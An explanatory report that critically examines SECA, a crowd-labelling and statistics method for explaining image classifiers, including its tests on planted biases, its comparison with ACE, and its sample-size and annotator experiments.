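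Balayn and colleagues ask for labels that are as specific as possible, because a computer can later merge "claw" and "antenna" into "lobster" but can't split "lobster" into its parts. The need for specific labels is also why they used people. When Soilis ran an automatic segmentation model on one of the ambulance photographs, it returned "building", "road", "car", "bus" and "van", but no stripes, lights or colours.

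### Step 3: making the words match

If one worker writes "cap" and another "hat", a computer will count two concepts. In the thesis, the user of the method therefore decides by hand which words mean the same thing, after correcting the spelling and converting everything to lower case. When several crowd workers have labelled an image, a label is kept only if at least half of them gave it. This filters out odd answers, but it also removes the label for a small flashing light that only one of three workers noticed.

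The published version automates the matching. It represents each word by its FastText vector, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "belly" and "stomach", have similar vectors. The k-means algorithm then sorts the words into $k$ clusters. It assigns each word to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its words' vectors, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. SECA replaces all the words in a cluster with the one closest to the centre.

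Somebody has to choose $k$. If it is too small, "stripe" and "window" end up together, and if it is too large, "tooth" and "teeth" stay apart. Balayn and colleagues use the silhouette score, which compares a word's average distance $a$ to the other words in its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the words in the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If "stomach" is 0.2 away from its own cluster and 0.8 from the next, its score is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. A negative score means the word would fit better in another cluster. The researchers choose the number of clusters, $k$, so that no cluster has negative scores and the scores are as even as possible across clusters. For the crowd workers' labels, $k$ was 125. A description such as "front light" belongs to two clusters, so SECA gives it a combined cluster.

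Most of the resulting clusters made sense, but FastText gives each word one vector regardless of what is in the picture, so the algorithm grouped a lobster's antenna with words for network equipment. It also merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which is harmless unless the user needs that level of detail. Some workers had written "man head" or "woman head" and others "human head", and the algorithm wrongly split these into two clusters, one of which then looked irrelevant to the predictions.

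Balayn and colleagues expect such errors to do little damage, because SECA later keeps only concepts with a statistically significant link to the predictions. This is a good argument for random mistakes, which weaken a link, but a weaker one for systematic mistakes. If SECA gives every lobster antenna the same wrong name, that name will be strongly linked to "lobster" and will easily pass the test. A reader would probably notice if the antennae were labelled as network equipment, but could miss a less obvious error.

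### Step 4: one row per image

SECA now builds a table with one row per image. Each row contains the predicted class and a 1 or 0 for every concept. Each label produces several columns, so if a worker has marked an orange stripe, the image gets a 1 under "stripe", "orange" and the pair "orange stripe". The invented rows below show why the pair needs its own column.

| Image | Predicted class | stripe | orange | orange stripe | light |
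|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambulance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ambulance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second ambulance has a white stripe and orange lettering, so it contains a stripe and something orange but no orange stripe. With these columns, a user can compare three explanations: the classifier may respond to stripes of any colour, to orange stripes in particular, or to anything orange.

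A concept can be present in the photograph and still get a 0. The second ambulance may well have a flashing light that the map did not highlight or that no worker labelled. The class in the table is the *predicted* one, as in CRAFT, so a van misclassified as an ambulance counts as an ambulance.

Because the binary table contains only ones and zeros, a faintly highlighted stripe counts as much as a bright one. Soilis also tried a numeric table that records the average brightness of the map inside each box. Both tables gave the same ten highest-ranked concepts for the pedestrians, but only seven of the ten matched for the vehicles, whose maps were noisier, and some concepts dropped out altogether. For example, workers had marked a window together with the side of the vehicle in 61% of ambulances and 31% of vans, a clear difference in the binary table. But the regions were brighter in the vans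 that had them, so the average brightness was similar for both classes, and the numeric table showed no significant link. The boxes must also be drawn more carefully for the numeric table, because dark pixels inside a box lower its average. Balayn and colleagues kept the binary table and left weighted values for future work.

### Step 5: linking concepts to predictions

For each column, SECA tests whether the concept and the predicted class are related. For example, in an invented sample of 300 images, the classifier predicts that half are ambulances and half are vans. Workers have marked "light" in 100 of the ambulances and 10 of the vans.

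| | light marked | light not marked | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambulance | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| van | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| total | 110 | 190 | 300 |

If lights had nothing to do with the prediction, the 110 images with a light should split about evenly, with 55 in each class, and the 190 others should split into 95 and 95. The chi-square test adds up how far the observed counts $O_i$ are from these expected counts $E_i$:

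$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} = \frac{45^2}{55} + \frac{45^2}{95} + \frac{45^2}{55} + \frac{45^2}{95} \approx 116$$

SECA keeps a concept if its p-value, the probability of getting a value at least as large by chance, is below 0.05. For a table of this shape, that means a value above 3.84. The value for the light is well above 3.84, so SECA keeps it.

Chi-square is a poor measure of how *strong* a link is, because it grows with the number of images. With ten times as many images and the same proportions, it would be about 1,163. SECA therefore converts it into Cramér's V, where $N$ is the number of images, $r$ the number of classes and $c$ the number of values a concept can take, which is always two:

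$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\, c-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{116}{300}} \approx 0.62$$

This is the typicality score. It would be 0 if lights were equally common in both classes, and 1 if workers had marked a light in every ambulance and no van.

V doesn't show which class a concept is associated with. If workers had marked lights in 100 vans and 10 ambulances, V would still be 0.62, so a user has to check the counts. V also can't show that a classifier relies on a concept for both classes. In the thesis, workers marked tyres in 64% of ambulances and 61% of vans, which gives a V of 0.02. The classifier may use tyres to recognize vehicles in general, but they don't distinguish ambulances from vans. For this reason, Balayn and colleagues also list how often each concept occurs in each class.

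In this example, an error in step 3 could make the classifier's most important concept seem much weaker than it is. If half of the workers had written "lamp" and the algorithm had failed to merge it with "light", each word would appear in 50 ambulances and 5 vans, and the V of each would be only 0.39.

SECA then adds a NOT column for every significant concept, with the ones and zeros swapped, and columns that join pairs of significant concepts with AND. A NOT column has the same V as the original, but it lets SECA test combinations such as a stripe without a light. It also describes cases where a classifier relies on an absence, such as a missing time stamp.

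Building pairs only from significant concepts keeps the table manageable but can miss concepts that are informative only in combination. For example, a city name and a time of day might each appear in half of the photographs of men and half of the photographs of women, but appear together only in photographs of women. Neither concept is linked to the prediction by itself, so SECA would not combine them, even though any photograph containing both shows a woman. Soilis deliberately created a set of pedestrian photographs with this pattern. The thesis version avoids the problem by testing combinations whether or not their parts are significant, but this requires many more tests.

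### Asking the table a question

An auditor who already has a suspicion can use the table to test it. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the classifier relies on the cross and the light, as it should, or on blue sky. SECA looks up the "blue sky" column. If there is no column yet for "cross AND light", SECA creates one by entering a 1 wherever both concepts have a 1. Nobody has to label new images or collect examples. The table below extends the invented sample with more concepts.

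| Concept | Ambulances (of 150) | Vans (of 150) | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | 100 | 10 | 0.62 |
| cross AND light | 60 | 1 | 0.49 |
| stripe | 90 | 20 | 0.48 |
| chassis | 30 | 75 | 0.31 |
| blue sky | 20 | 16 | 0.04 |
| wheel | 95 | 92 | 0.02 |

The combination of cross and light is strongly linked to the prediction "ambulance", while the link for blue sky is far from significant, which would reassure the auditor. If workers had instead marked blue sky in 60 ambulances and 20 vans, its V would be 0.30, and the auditor would have good reason to look at the training photographs.

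A developer without a hypothesis can read the same table from the top to find out what the classifier relies on. Here, the developer would find that it associates lights, crosses and stripes with ambulances, and a visible chassis with vans. The developer can ignore sky and wheels when looking for what distinguishes the two.

For open questions, SECA has two more tools, which can find combinations of more than two concepts. One is association rule mining, first developed to find rules in supermarket data, such as "customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk". In SECA, the left side of a rule consists of concepts and the right side is a predicted class. The Apriori algorithm makes the search feasible by starting with single concepts that occur often and extending only those. If "cross" is rare, "cross AND stripe" must be at least as rare, so the algorithm skips it.

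SECA ranks the rules by lift, which states how much more common a class is among images with the concept than among all images. For the rule "light implies ambulance" in the invented sample, it is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{ambulance} \mid \text{light})}{P(\text{ambulance})} = \frac{100/110}{150/300} \approx 1.82$$

A lift of 1 means that the concept and the class are not linked. The highest possible lift is 1 divided by the class's share of the images, which is 2 here, and even a concept marked in only one image can reach it. If workers marked a ladder in one ambulance and in no van, the rule "ladder implies ambulance" would have a lift of 2 and rank above the light.

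Soilis ran into this problem repeatedly. For the sea and freshwater animals, the top 20 rules all had a lift of 3.19. In another test, workers had marked a white year number on 74 photographs of women and, by mistake, on one of a man. This error lowered the lift from 2 to 1.97 and dropped one of the most important concepts to eleventh place. The maximum lift also differs between classes. Concepts found only on tench had a lift of 3.19 and those found only on sharks 2.73, merely because the sample contained more sharks.

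The usual remedy is to require a minimum support, where support is the share of all images that contain both the concept and the class. The light has a support of 100/300 = 0.33, and the ladder has a support of 0.003. When Soilis required a support of at least 0.2, nine of the ten best rules for the animals agreed with the ten concepts that had the highest V. A threshold this high can also remove real but uncommon patterns, so the user has to decide which kind of error is worse.

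The other tool is a decision tree, which learns to predict the classifier's output from the table through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether an image contains a light, and the next whether it contains a stripe. Each path through the tree is a rule, and SECA reports how accurate the rule is and how many images it covers. In the pedestrian task, one rule predicted "male" for images with none of the labels "long", "ear", "background", "black" and "road", and it was correct for 96% of the 25 images it covered.

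Such rules can be precise, but the lower branches are based on very few images. The pedestrian table had 78 columns and only 300 rows, so the tree could find patterns that exist only in this sample. Balayn and colleagues therefore advise using the first few levels and the most accurate branches. A tree can also understate a concept's importance. Soilis trained one classifier on photographs with white dates on women and yellow dates on men. Cramér's V was high for both colours, 0.83 for white and 0.94 for yellow. But once the tree had split the images by yellow, splitting them by white added little, so yellow received an importance of 0.92 and white only 0.05. Soilis recommends the chi-square test and Cramér's V over the other two tools, since users can apply them to any column and the results are easier to read.

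### Many tests, some false hits

A concept unrelated to the predictions still has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 0.05 level. This is acceptable for an auditor who asks one question, but a developer who tests all 78 concepts in the pedestrian table should expect about four false hits (78 × 0.05 = 3.9) if none of them matters. Combining concepts quickly increases this number. Soilis counted 1,265 possible queries for the pedestrians, and 3,932 with NOT columns, which would produce about 63 and 197 false hits at the same level.

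Neither the thesis nor the paper corrects for this. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 78 tests, a concept would need a p-value below about 0.0006 instead of 0.05.

The researchers disregard concepts with a V of 0.2 or less, because these tend to be rare and to change from one sample of images to the next. This cutoff partly substitutes for a multiple-testing correction. With two classes and 300 images, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square value of 0.2² × 300 = 12 and a p-value of about 0.0005, which is slightly stricter than the Bonferroni threshold for 78 tests. For 1,265 tests, the cutoff would have to be about 0.24. A concept with a V of 0.5 or 0.6 passes both cutoffs, but one with a V of 0.21 passes only the lower one.

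The cutoff protects less against false hits when the sample is small. With 100 images, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, hardly stricter than the original threshold. The cutoff also protects less when there are three classes. In a sample of 300 animals, the p-value at the cutoff is then about 0.0025, so 1,265 tests would produce about three false hits instead of fewer than one.

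Even a single test is unreliable for rare concepts, because the chi-square calculation is an approximation that works poorly for small counts. By the formula above, a ladder marked in four ambulances and no vans would be significant, with a chi-square value of 4.05, but four marks placed at random would all fall into the same class about 12% of the time. The cutoff removes this concept because its V is only 0.12.

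The rules and trees have no such safeguard. Both search through many combinations and report the best, so an accurate branch that covers 25 images is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had predicted it in advance. A developer could explore half of the labelled images and then test the most interesting findings on the other half, where each is tested once instead of being picked from hundreds.

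## Did SECA find what the classifiers had learned?

Nobody knows which concepts an ordinary classifier uses, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Balayn and colleagues therefore created classifiers for which they knew some of the concepts. They added a regularity to the training photographs, such as a date stamp that differs between the classes, trained a classifier on them, and checked whether SECA reported it. Such a regularity is called a planted bias.

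### The tasks and the planted biases

The researchers used the same pedestrian, animal and vehicle tasks they had used to develop the method. They acknowledge the limits of labelling people as either male or female, but found no other suitable dataset. Soilis cropped the pedestrian photographs to the head and upper body, producing about 49,000 small images. The animal task used 4,500 photographs, divided equally between lobsters, great white sharks and tench.

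Most experiments used Inception V3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For comparison, the researchers also explained VGG16, an older network trained on the same classes, because earlier research had found that it responds to noticeably different pixels than Inception V3 does.

They planted five biases in the pedestrian photographs:

| Bias | Women | Men | What gives the class away |
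|---|---|---|---|
| Time | date | date and time | whether there is a time |
| Colour | white date | yellow date | the colour |
| City | date alone, or date, time and city | date and time, or date and city | time and city together |
| Coloured time | white date, or yellow date and time | yellow date, or white date and time | colour and time together |
| Orientation | seen from behind | seen from the front | hair or face |

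They fine-tuned Inception V3, continuing its training on only the three animals or the two vehicles, without adding anything to the photographs. They expected this to make the network rely more on backgrounds, because nearly all the sharks are in the sea, the lobsters tend to be on plates, and an angler is often holding the tench.

A planted bias is only useful as a test if the classifier learns it. The classifier trained on unaltered pedestrian photographs was 76.25% accurate, while the four trained on stamped photographs reached at least 98.98%. The people in the stamped photographs were no easier to tell apart, so the classifiers must have used the stamps. The planted orientation bias raised accuracy to 90.46%.

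The evidence for the animals is much weaker. Accuracy rose from 88% to 97.56% after fine-tuning, but choosing between three classes is easier than choosing between 1,000, so the network could have improved without using plates or water at all. The background bias is therefore expected rather than known. Kim and colleagues had a better check in their caption experiment, where they removed the captions and measured how much accuracy fell.

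### What SECA reported

For the time bias, "hour" and "minute" both had a Cramér's V of 0.93. The published paper links them to the women's photographs, but the times were on the men's. This mistake is easy to make because Cramér's V doesn't show which group of photographs a concept is associated with.

"Day" had a V of only 0.24. The saliency maps often missed the date on the women's photographs and highlighted the place where the time would have been. Soilis concluded that the classifier was detecting whether a time was present. This fits the planted bias, but the label "hour" may be too specific. A network that responds to any white marks in that part of the picture would produce the same maps, and a person would label them "hour" too.

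For the colour bias, "yellow year" came first at 0.96, just ahead of "yellow" by itself. The scores for the two biases that require a combination were lower: 0.45 for "city AND hour" and 0.60 for "yellow hour". This doesn't mean that SECA detected them less well. Each of these combinations occurs in only half of the women's photographs and none of the men's. In a balanced sample of 200 images, the highest possible score is then

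$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{66.7}{200}} \approx 0.58$$

The 0.60 is slightly higher because a random sample does not split exactly in half. So SECA found the coloured times almost perfectly and the city names fairly well. Under the published rule for combining concepts, it would probably have missed the city names, because neither "city" nor "hour" alone reached a V of 0.2 in Soilis's results.

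Balayn and colleagues write that the few possibly irrelevant concepts in these tests always had a V below 0.2. One example is "coat", which had a V of 0.19 for the city bias. People labelled it because coats appeared next to the text. But Soilis's full list for the colour bias contains "shirt" at 0.62, and shirts had nothing to do with the planted colours. The highlighting may have extended from the date to the clothing behind it more often in one class than in the other. A developer who didn't know which bias had been planted would have taken "shirt" for one of the classifier's main concepts.

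For orientation, "hair" had a V of 0.71, "neck" 0.61 and "cheek" 0.48, as one would expect if the women have their backs to the camera and the men face it. In the unaltered photographs, "hair" was not significant, since both sexes have it, but "long hair" had a V of 0.48 and "short hair" 0.43.

After fine-tuning on the animals, "water" had a V of 0.70, "grass" 0.58 and "plate" 0.35. Balayn and colleagues say that these concepts were not relevant before fine-tuning, but their results for the original network include "water" at 0.60 and "white plate" at 0.31. Grass and trees show a clearer change, because they appear only in the results for the fine-tuned network.

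For the vehicles, SECA's results did not show the expected shift to backgrounds after fine-tuning. The top concept changed from "stripe" (0.50) to "light" (0.61), and the highest background concept listed was "road" (0.32). A flashing light is a feature that an ambulance classifier should use. Either fine-tuning did not make this network rely on backgrounds, or it did and SECA mostly failed to detect it. The experiment doesn't show which, because nobody had established what the fine-tuned network used.

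### Was SECA more informative than ACE?

Balayn and colleagues also asked whether SECA's explanations are more useful than those of ACE, which groups image segments by their activations. ACE presents each concept as a set of ten patches without a name, so the researchers had to name the patches before comparing the two methods. In the thesis, a name had to fit at least three of the ten patches, and in the published version at least five.

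It was often difficult to name what the patches in a set had in common. In one set for ambulances, six patches showed a black bumper, and the others showed a black shirt, a black window, a black road and the black side of a vehicle. Soilis called the set "black bumper". In another set, three patches showed windows, three showed bumpers, and grey was prominent in all ten, so he settled on "grey window OR grey bumper".

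Most of the names were colours, with or without an object. For the pedestrians, ACE returned mainly grey, white and brown, while SECA returned long and short hair. For the fine-tuned animal classifier, it returned only "white OR light grey" and "white OR beige", which could refer to plates, faces or hands. A developer who learns that a classifier associates lobsters with plates can add photographs of lobsters without plates, but there is no obvious way to act on "white".

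SECA can also show that the same object indicates different classes depending on what appears with it. The side of a vehicle with a stripe indicated an ambulance, and the side with a visible chassis indicated a van. ACE could show this only if both objects were in the same patch.

The comparison still favours SECA in some ways. SECA's concepts have names by design, whereas the researchers named ACE's patches themselves and then judged which names were more informative. No independent reader compared the explanations. Soilis also ran ACE with the minimum settings its developers suggest. All eight of ACE's shark concepts had a p-value of 0.066, above his threshold of 0.05. He reported them with a warning because they were the only ones he had for that class.

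The two methods also have different aims, as Soilis points out. SECA identifies concepts that distinguish an ambulance from a van, while ACE identifies concepts that raise the network's confidence in "ambulance" out of all the classes it can predict. The colour black scored 1.0 in ACE, the highest possible score, but had a V of only 0.09 in SECA, because people had labelled something black in 83% of ambulances and 75% of vans. Both results can be correct, as with the tyres earlier. Sorting SECA's concepts by frequency would give a list closer to ACE's.

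SECA's decision tree was less informative than its statistical tests. In the pedestrian task it overfitted, picking up chance patterns in a small table. "Long" had an importance of 0.275, followed by "road" at 0.058 and "car" at 0.045. Both ranked above "neck" and "ear", which the other tools had found more important. One branch of the tree ended in four photographs classified as women because someone had labelled a road in them. Soilis suggests that this may be an edge case in the classifier's behaviour, but a tree with 78 columns to choose from will easily separate four images by chance. He left pairs such as "black hair" out of the tree because they would have increased the number of columns to 273.

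### The people who labelled the images

Soilis and the doctoral student supervising him labelled the images in all these experiments. They agreed beforehand on what to label and how specific to be, and one of them then labelled each set alone. This made the labels consistent and avoided the mismatched vocabulary of crowd workers. But it also means that the people looking for the planted biases knew what those biases were.

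Hiding the predicted class normally protects against this kind of influence, but in the stamped photographs, anyone who knows the design can tell the class from the stamp. If the map is faint or blurred, a person who expects a yellow date is more likely to see one. Soilis acknowledges that using a single annotator introduces bias.

He also describes a subtler problem with the pedestrians. In some images, the map highlighted only part of a person's hair, but the annotators could see the whole photograph and wrote "long hair" or "short hair". He says he does not know whether the classifier is sensitive to length. It might respond to dark texture beside the neck, for instance, which would be more common in people with long hair. The annotators may have added the length themselves, based on what they saw outside the highlighted area.

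### Photographs or classifier?

A more basic objection, original to this report, is that a high V may reflect the photographs rather than the classifier.

The classifier affects SECA's table in two ways. It supplies the predicted class of each image, and its saliency maps determine which parts of the image people label. If a classifier is almost always right, its predictions nearly match the true classes, which were known before anyone trained it. The table below shows how many wrong predictions to expect in a sample of 300 images, based on the accuracies in the thesis.

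| Classifier | Accuracy | Expected errors in 300 images |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians with stamps | at least 98.98% | 3 or fewer |
| Animals, fine-tuned | 97.56% | 7 |
| Pedestrians by orientation | 90.46% | 29 |
| Animals, Inception V3 | 88% | 36 |
| Animals, VGG16 | 80.67% | 58 |
| Vehicles, Inception V3 | 77% | 69 |
| Pedestrians, unaltered | 76.25% | 71 |

Soilis used samples of 200 images for the stamped pedestrians, so about two predictions would differ from the true class. Anything SECA shows about these classifiers, beyond what is in the photographs, must therefore come from the maps.

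Listing everything visible in each photograph with the time bias would have revealed the planted bias more clearly than SECA did, without using any information from the network. Every man's photograph contains an hour and no woman's does, so "hour" would have a V of 1, compared with 0.93 in SECA. Every photograph contains a day, so "day" would have a V of 0, compared with 0.24 in SECA.

The same could be true of the sharks. If nearly all of them are in the sea, water will be strongly associated with the class "shark" even if the network recognizes sharks by their fins. A map that highlights a little of the water around a fin, by accident or because the fin has no sharp edge, is enough to put "water" in the table.

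The maps might still contribute a lot. Researchers could find out by having people label the same photographs without maps and calculating V again. If "water" has about the same score both times, SECA has mostly described the photographs. If the score is much higher or lower with the maps, the difference has to do with the classifier or the mapping method. Neither the thesis nor the paper includes this comparison. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) link to the code and result files on their companion page, *The Web Conference (WWW) 2021*, and offer the data on request, so another group could make the comparison.

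The objection is weaker for less accurate classifiers, since their predictions differ more often from the true labels. The pedestrian classifier made about 71 errors on 300 unaltered photographs, so a user could check from the existing table alone whether the men it misclassified as women had long hair more often than other men. If they did, this would be better evidence that the classifier relies on hair length than the overall V of 0.48, which is partly due to more women than men having long hair.

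### Same photographs, different classifiers

Comparing classifiers on the same kind of photographs avoids the objection, because a difference in the scores then can't come from the photographs.

Soilis's full results for the stamped pedestrians contain one such comparison. Although the stamps did not change anybody's hair, the V of "long hair" was 0.48 for the classifier trained on unaltered photographs, 0.24 with the time bias and 0.30 with the colour bias. For the other two kinds of stamp, hair length is missing from the results, which go down to about 0.2. We would expect this pattern if the classifiers trained on stamped photographs had switched from hair to stamps and SECA had detected the change. It is better evidence for the method than the stamps' high scores, although annotators who were concentrating on the stamps may also have paid less attention to hair.

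The researchers also compared Inception V3 with VGG16 on the three animals. Seven of the ten highest-ranked concepts were the same for both networks, including lobster claws and the bodies of tench and sharks. "Shark head" ranked ninth for VGG16, with a V of 0.80, but was not in Inception's top ten, where the lowest score was 0.68. Inception's list instead included shark fins and tench heads.

Balayn and colleagues conclude that Inception uses the fins and tench heads but VGG16 does not. This is too strong, because "tench head" ranks 17th and "grey shark fin" 19th for VGG16 in the thesis. The networks may differ only in how strongly these concepts are linked to their predictions.

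Soilis used 300 random images to explain each network but does not say whether they were the same 300. If they were not, some of the difference is due to sampling. In the researchers' tests, the average sampling error was about 0.03 for samples of this size, so sampling is unlikely to explain the gap of at least 0.12 for the shark's head. The two fine-tuning experiments allow the same kind of comparison. The ambulances had as many stripes after fine-tuning as before, so the change from "stripe" to "light" also suggests that SECA responds to the classifier.

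These comparisons show that SECA's output depends on the network, but they can't confirm that it is correct, because nobody knows whether VGG16 uses the shark's head. In the tests with planted biases, the correct answer is known, but someone could find it from the photographs alone, without the classifier. To avoid both problems, the researchers could train a classifier on photographs in which only the men have a time stamp, then use SECA to explain its predictions on new photographs with time stamps on a random half of them. A classifier that relies on the time stamp would label about half of the women as men. The time stamps would be unrelated to the true classes in the new photographs, so a high V for "hour" would have to come from the classifier.

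## How many images and what kind of annotators does SECA need?

People have to label every image that goes into SECA's table, so the method is practical only if a moderate number of images is enough and ordinary workers can label them. Balayn and colleagues tested both conditions on the same pedestrian, animal and vehicle tasks, and also varied how detailed the labels were.

### The number of images

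For each classifier, they labelled 800 images and picked 400 at random as a reference. They drew smaller samples from the other 400, starting at 20 images and increasing in steps of ten, and compared SECA's results for each sample with those for the reference. They did this ten times with new random draws. Soilis, however, describes the smaller samples as coming from all 800 images. If so, about half of each sample would also be in the reference, which would inflate the agreement.

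Recall is the share of the reference's significant concepts that the smaller sample yields. Precision is the share of the sample's significant concepts that are in the reference. If the reference contains 50 concepts and a sample yields 40, of which 36 are in the reference, recall is 36/50 = 0.72 and precision is 36/40 = 0.9.

| Cramér's V in the reference | Images needed to find the concept reliably |
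|---|---|
| above 0.4 | about 100 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 to 300 |
| up to 0.2 | more than 400 |

Recall was much lower when all concepts were counted. Even with 400 images, it was only about 0.6 for the pedestrian task and 0.8 for the others. So a second sample of pedestrian photographs, as large as the first and labelled by the same person, missed about four in ten of the first sample's concepts. Most of the missed concepts had a V of 0.2 or less.

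Weak links need more images because of how the test works. With two classes, the chi-square value equals $N V^2$, where $N$ is the number of images, and it has to exceed 3.84. A concept with a V of 0.4 would reach this value with 24 images if every sample mirrored the whole dataset. Real samples vary, so at that size the concept would pass only about half of the time. For it to pass nine times out of ten, a standard calculation gives roughly

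$$N \approx \frac{10.5}{V^2}$$

That is 66 images for a V of 0.4, 263 for 0.2 and 1,050 for 0.1. The first two figures fit the experiment well, and the third is more than the researchers labelled for any task. Red hair, a typical weak concept, had a V of 0.12 because people labelled it in 4% of the women's photographs and none of the men's. A sample of 100 photographs would contain about two such women, and one sample in eight would contain none.

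Precision fell as the samples grew. For the original animal classifier, it went from about 1 in the smallest samples to 0.93 with 200 images and 0.9 with 300. The same formula explains this. With two classes and 20 images, only concepts with a V above 0.44 can pass the test, but with 400 images any concept with a V above 0.1 passes. Many weak concepts therefore pass in larger samples, and it is largely luck whether they are also in the reference. With the researchers' cutoff of 0.2, precision stayed above 0.9 at every sample size.

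The V values were off by 0.2 on average with 20 images and by 0.026 with 300. In Soilis's results, the average error was below 0.1 with 100 images. That is enough for a developer who only wants to know the main concepts, but the order of those concepts is not very reliable at that point.

The researchers had expected some tasks to need more images than others, because of an extra class or more varied photographs, but they found little difference. Soilis suggests that opposite effects cancelled out. People used 103 different words for the vehicles and only 68 for the pedestrians, but the vehicle concepts appeared together more often, which makes combinations easier to detect. The animal task has a third class, but many of its concepts, such as lobster claws, occur in only one class and so stand out quickly. This explanation is plausible, but Soilis proposed it after seeing the results, and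 four classifiers are too few to separate the effects.

The experiment also measures only whether SECA's results are stable, not whether they are correct. The reference comes from the same classifier, saliency method and annotators as the smaller samples, so any systematic error affects both. The experiment shows that 300 images are enough to get nearly the same results as 400.

### How detailed the labels should be

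To test the effect of granularity, Balayn and colleagues took their own labels for the fine-tuned animal classifier and merged them into broader ones. They then ran SECA on three versions:

| Level | Labels for the animal | Labels for the background | Some of the concepts found, with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | lobster | background | lobster 0.95, tench 0.92, background AND lobster 0.89 |
| Medium | claw, body, head | food, nature | tench body 0.89, lobster claw 0.85, water 0.70, food 0.46 |
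| Fine | the smallest parts people could identify | rice, tomato, pavement | tench body 0.90, lobster claw 0.83, face 0.65, grass 0.58, plate 0.35 |

The coarse results are correct but nearly useless. A V of 0.95 for "lobster" shows little except that the map usually highlights part of the lobster when the classifier predicts one. The developer also learns that the background affects predictions, but not whether this is a problem. Water behind a shark may be a reasonable clue, but a plate under a lobster is not.

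Medium labels make this distinction, and the researchers consider them sufficient for checking whether a classifier works sensibly. A developer needs fine labels to repair a dataset. For example, the tench is associated with "human body part" and "clothes" at the medium level, and the fine labels show that these are mostly faces and shirts. The developer then knows to look for photographs of tench without an angler behind them.

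Fine labels can make a class look less important than it is, because they divide it into many concepts with lower scores. The researchers correct this by joining the parts with OR. The shark's parts each had a V of about 0.65 or less, but the merged concept had 0.83. To see why with invented numbers, suppose a sample contains 100 images of each animal, and people have labelled a fin in 50 of the shark images and in no others. The V of "fin" is then 0.63. If 80 of the shark images have a label for a fin, a head or both, "fin OR head" has a V of 0.85.

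Balayn and colleagues note that 0.83 is higher than the 0.74 for background concepts, and take this as a sign that the classifier may be working correctly. The comparison is fair only if they merged the background concepts to the same extent. They don't say whether they did, and merging water, sky and seabed might raise the background score too.

More detailed concepts also require more images. In Soilis's results, people labelled a claw in 80% of the lobster images (V = 0.85), a *brown* claw in 21% (V = 0.39) and a *spotted* claw in 4% (V = 0.17). Using the formula above, adjusted for three classes, it would take roughly 20, 80 and 440 images respectively to detect these concepts reliably.

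Colours were an exception, since merging them into seven main colours, or into dark and light shades, hardly changed the explanations. The researchers think this is because people can easily name only a few colours, and suggest a computer could identify finer shades from the pixels.

### Paid workers and trained annotators

Soilis had avoided crowd workers in his own experiments because he expected them to rush, miss things and lack the vocabulary. The later paper tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each assignment had ten images with their saliency maps, and three workers labelled each set. The workers came from the UK and the US and had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 85%. The instructions encouraged them to look up specialist terms.

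An assignment took 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 11. Most workers who finished in under 15 minutes gave only one or two simple labels per image, while the slower ones gave 2.8 on average. Workers rated the different parts of the task between 3.1 and 3.3 for difficulty, on a scale from 1 (easy) to 5 (difficult). Few labelled everything the map highlighted, but together the three workers usually labelled all of it.

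For the fine-tuned animal classifier, Balayn and colleagues compared the concepts SECA found from the workers' labels with those it found from their own:

| Detail of the researchers' labels | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

At the fine level, more than half of the workers' concepts had no match among the researchers' concepts. The researchers attribute most of this to their matching program, which paired two concepts if their word vectors were similar enough. The researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce" where the workers had written "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid", and the program treated the researchers' concepts as missing. The error in V is largest at the coarse level because the researchers merged only their own labels. The program then compared "lobster"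 with the workers' separate words for its parts, each of which has a lower V.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The workers' labels revealed the water, plates, grass and people that the researchers expected in the backgrounds. Only a few items were really missing, such as corn and lemon, which tend to be small and behind the main object. The labels are also useful evidence about SECA, because the workers, unlike the researchers, didn't know anyone was looking for backgrounds.

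The rise in recall from 0.61 to 1.0 is weaker evidence that the workers noticed the right things but named them more specifically. Recall would probably rise anyway as the researchers' labels become broader, since there are fewer concepts left to find and almost any label for part of a lobster can match "lobster".

Differences in vocabulary can also make the explanation itself wrong. If SECA fails to merge "soup" and "liquid", each gets too low a V, as with "lamp" and "light" earlier, and a developer who relies on crowd labels would see these lower scores too. The average error of 0.18 is about seven times the sampling error with 300 images. An error of that size could easily push a concept that should have a V of 0.35 below the cutoff of 0.2, and the concept would disappear.

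It would have helped to go through all the unmatched concepts by hand and count how many had an equivalent. A second trained annotator could also have labelled the same images, to show how much agreement to expect from careful people. If two trained annotators matched only 70% of each other's concepts, the workers' 61% would look rather good.

The workers were sometimes more precise than the researchers, distinguishing dorsal, caudal and pectoral fins where the researchers wrote only "fin". Balayn and colleagues consider this the main advantage of a crowd, because several people notice different things and some know the subject. However, the majority rule in Soilis's thesis would remove "dorsal fin" unless two of the three workers wrote it.

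A specific word can also be wrong. The researchers count fish names such as "muskellunge", "carp" and "tench" among the workers' contributions, but the fish in this class are supposed to be tench, so the first two are probably mistakes. The trained annotators also got the species wrong, calling the tench a trout throughout the thesis. Their error did not affect the statistics because they always used the same name, whereas three workers who choose three different species split one concept into three.

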